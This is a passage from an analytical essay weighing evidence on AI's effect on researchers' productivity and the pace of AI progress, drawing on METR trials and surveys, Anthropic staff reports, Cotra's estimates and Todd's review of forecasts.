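METR had also cut developers' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made them less willing to work without AI. Other developers ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else in the meantime, so they couldn't say how long any one task had taken. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to allow for the missing tasks and developers. It estimated a speed-up of about 20%, compared with 6% in METR's data overall, but it deliberately used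 assumptions that favor a high figure. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models do speed developers up, but that this type of trial can no longer reliably measure by how much.

#### Wrong about the level, perhaps right about the change

When judging acceleration, whether people overstate their uplift matters less than whether they overstate it more each year. A survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026) provides a little evidence on this. Respondents estimated how much more valuable their work was because of AI. The median estimate was 1.3 times for March 2025, in retrospect, and 2 times for March 2026. They expected 2.5 times for March 2027.

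The figure for March 2025 looks too high, at least for experienced programmers, because METR's first trial measured a slowdown in those months. The 1.5-fold increase from 1.3 to 2 looks more plausible. Between the two trials, developers' measured productivity with AI rose from 0.84 to 1.22 times their productivity without it, counting only returning developers in the second trial. This is also about a 1.5-fold increase. People may therefore overstate the level of their uplift but not its growth.

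This is a rough comparison between different people, the intervals are wide, and selection probably made the second trial's figure too low. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded to the survey. METR could see the public work of two people who claimed a gain of at least tenfold, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees, many of whom knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

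### Two times, four times, twelve times

Anthropic's employees have reported much larger gains than these. The median uplift reported in company surveys rose from about 2x with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to 4x with Mythos Preview in March. The Decoder reports that 130 employees took part in the March survey. By November the figure was about 12x, according to informal reports, cited by Cotra, from staff using internal models. Taken at face value, these figures mean that uplift grew about sixfold in nine months.

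People who have looked closely at the productivity gain tend to give lower numbers. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt writes that reasonably informed employees who had thought about the question in some detail put the gain closer to 1.5x than 4x. His own estimate was around 1.6x, and Anthropic also thought 4x was somewhat too high.

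The three company figures were gathered in quite different ways, so the growth between them is uncertain too. Fewer than 20 people answered the survey on Opus 4.6. METR reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report and criticized the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The March figure comes from a poll on the company's chat system, and the latest comes from informal reports.

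Such answers may also exaggerate growth because gains in speed can exceed gains in value. METR distinguishes speed (how long the same tasks would have taken without AI) from value (how much more useful work a person produces). Suppose a researcher uses AI to finish a normal eight-hour day's work in four hours. She spends the other four building charts that would have taken 40 hours by hand but are worth only as much as two hours of her usual work. She has done 48 hours of tasks in eight, a sixfold gain in speed, but the value of her day's work has risen only 1.25-fold, from eight hours' worth to ten.

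In METR's survey, the median gain was 3 times for speed but between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the question's wording. METR guesses that Anthropic's employees tend to answer in terms of speed. As AI speeds up more kinds of low-value work, people will do more of it, and the gap between speed and value should widen. Reported uplift could then grow faster than real uplift, making progress appear to accelerate when it has not.

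#### Checks that don't rely on impressions

Another approach is to count output instead of asking people. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Research also involves work other than coding, and in the simplest economic model, the two kinds of work matter equally and total output is the square root of their product. If code output rises eightfold and other work stays the same, the uplift in total output is √8, or about 2.8. Kwa found an uplift above 2 in all the models he tried.

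Kwa assumed that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. If AI uses twice as many lines to do the same job, the eightfold increase in code is really fourfold, and the uplift falls to √4, or 2. If much of the new code is also barely useful, the uplift is smaller still. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion, and Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

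METR (2026) tried another method on seven of its own employees. It used a language model to estimate, from 5,305 records of their work with the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026, how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. Dividing these estimates by the time the employees had spent gave time-savings factors of 1.5 to 13. The method covers only tasks for which people chose to use AI, including tasks they might otherwise have skipped, so it measures speed on part of their work rather than the value of all of it.

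#### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Cotra works backward from METR's estimate, based on benchmark scores, that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled. She asks how much faster researchers would have to work for AI to have caused this.

Her argument begins with the two sources of capability, more computing power for training and better software, which makes each unit of computing power go further. AI researchers speed up only the software part. If software normally supplies a share s of progress and now improves x times as fast, then

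overall pace = s·x + (1 − s).

For the overall pace to double, x must equal 1 + 1/s. This gives 2.5 if software supplies two-thirds of progress and 3 if it supplies half, which matches the range Cotra gives. She widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it are both uncertain.

Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally in finding better software, so the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Making discoveries two to three times as fast without extra computing power then requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher pace, each improvement takes more work than it did at the start, which raises her estimate of the labour required to about ten times as much.

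Tenfold here means that researchers get ten days' work done in a day. Turning each researcher into a team of ten would achieve less, because teams lose time to coordination. Cotra notes that her estimate is surprisingly close to the 12 times that employees report, though she calls her own figure very uncertain.

The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because other reasonable conversions from uplift to pace give very different results. Doubling the pace takes less than a sixfold uplift under the rule pace = uplift^0.4, but about fortyfold by Anthropic's estimate. The table applies both conversions, assuming a power law for Anthropic's as well, to the reported uplift and to two lower values:

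| Real uplift | Pace, if uplift^0.4 | Pace, if doubling takes fortyfold uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 12 times, as reported | 2.7 times | 1.6 times |
| 8 times, if staff overstate as much as the developers in METR's first trial | 2.3 times | 1.5 times |
| 4.8 times, if they overstate as much as Greenblatt thought they did for Mythos Preview | 1.9 times | 1.3 times |

All six results fall within the 1.1 to 2.9 range of METR's alternative analyses of Anthropic's benchmark scores. The measured pace is compatible with employees being right about their uplift or overstating it by a factor of 2.5, so their reports can't confirm that progress has doubled. Cotra's calculation can't confirm the reports either, because it assumes that AI caused the doubling. It is more useful as a test of consistency. Anyone who believes that AI has doubled the pace should also believe that researchers get several times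 as much done, and should be able to look for that in their work.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Experts' recent forecasts of AI progress were mostly too low, the opposite of what we would expect if experts generally exaggerated its speed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Only the leaders of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

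Some of the misses were large. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had passed that by July. Todd, whom critics had accused of believing the companies' hype, had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but the best models reached 94% by September.

These misses are good evidence that people who follow AI closely don't always expect too much, but weaker evidence that progress sped up. Someone who underestimates steady exponential growth will forecast too little every year, even if the doubling time never changes. Flaws in benchmarks can also make forecasts of their scores look too low. For example, if training that resembles the tests raised scores on FrontierMath, forecasters would look too cautious even if they had judged the models' real ability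 correctly. Revenue forecasts don't have this problem, although revenue can rise for reasons other than better models. And because all the forecasts cover the same 18 months, the misses may all reflect the same unexpected development.

Cotra's January forecast shows that a careful forecaster can guess too low. She predicted a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she explains that the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but she went higher because she suspected the trend had sped up. After METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

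Her second forecast was probably much closer. At the 3.6-month doubling time METR measured in November, the horizon would grow eightfold between Opus 4.6 and the end of the year. It would reach about 100 hours starting from METR's published estimate for Opus 4.6, or about 60 hours starting from the noise-adjusted estimate. She may have raised her forecast slightly too much in response to one surprising result, but ignoring that result would have been a much larger mistake.

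AI experts can err in both directions. In METR's first trial, machine-learning specialists greatly overestimated how much AI would help programmers. In Todd's comparison, AI experts underestimated how quickly AI would improve. These errors are compatible because a model can get better at self-contained tasks much faster than people learn to get useful work out of it. No single discount therefore suits all expert claims about speed. Dividing self-reported uplift by 1.5 or more is sensible given METR's trial. But halving Cotra's January forecast on the same grounds would have given a horizon of 12 hours for the end of 2026, a level that METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 had reached by February.
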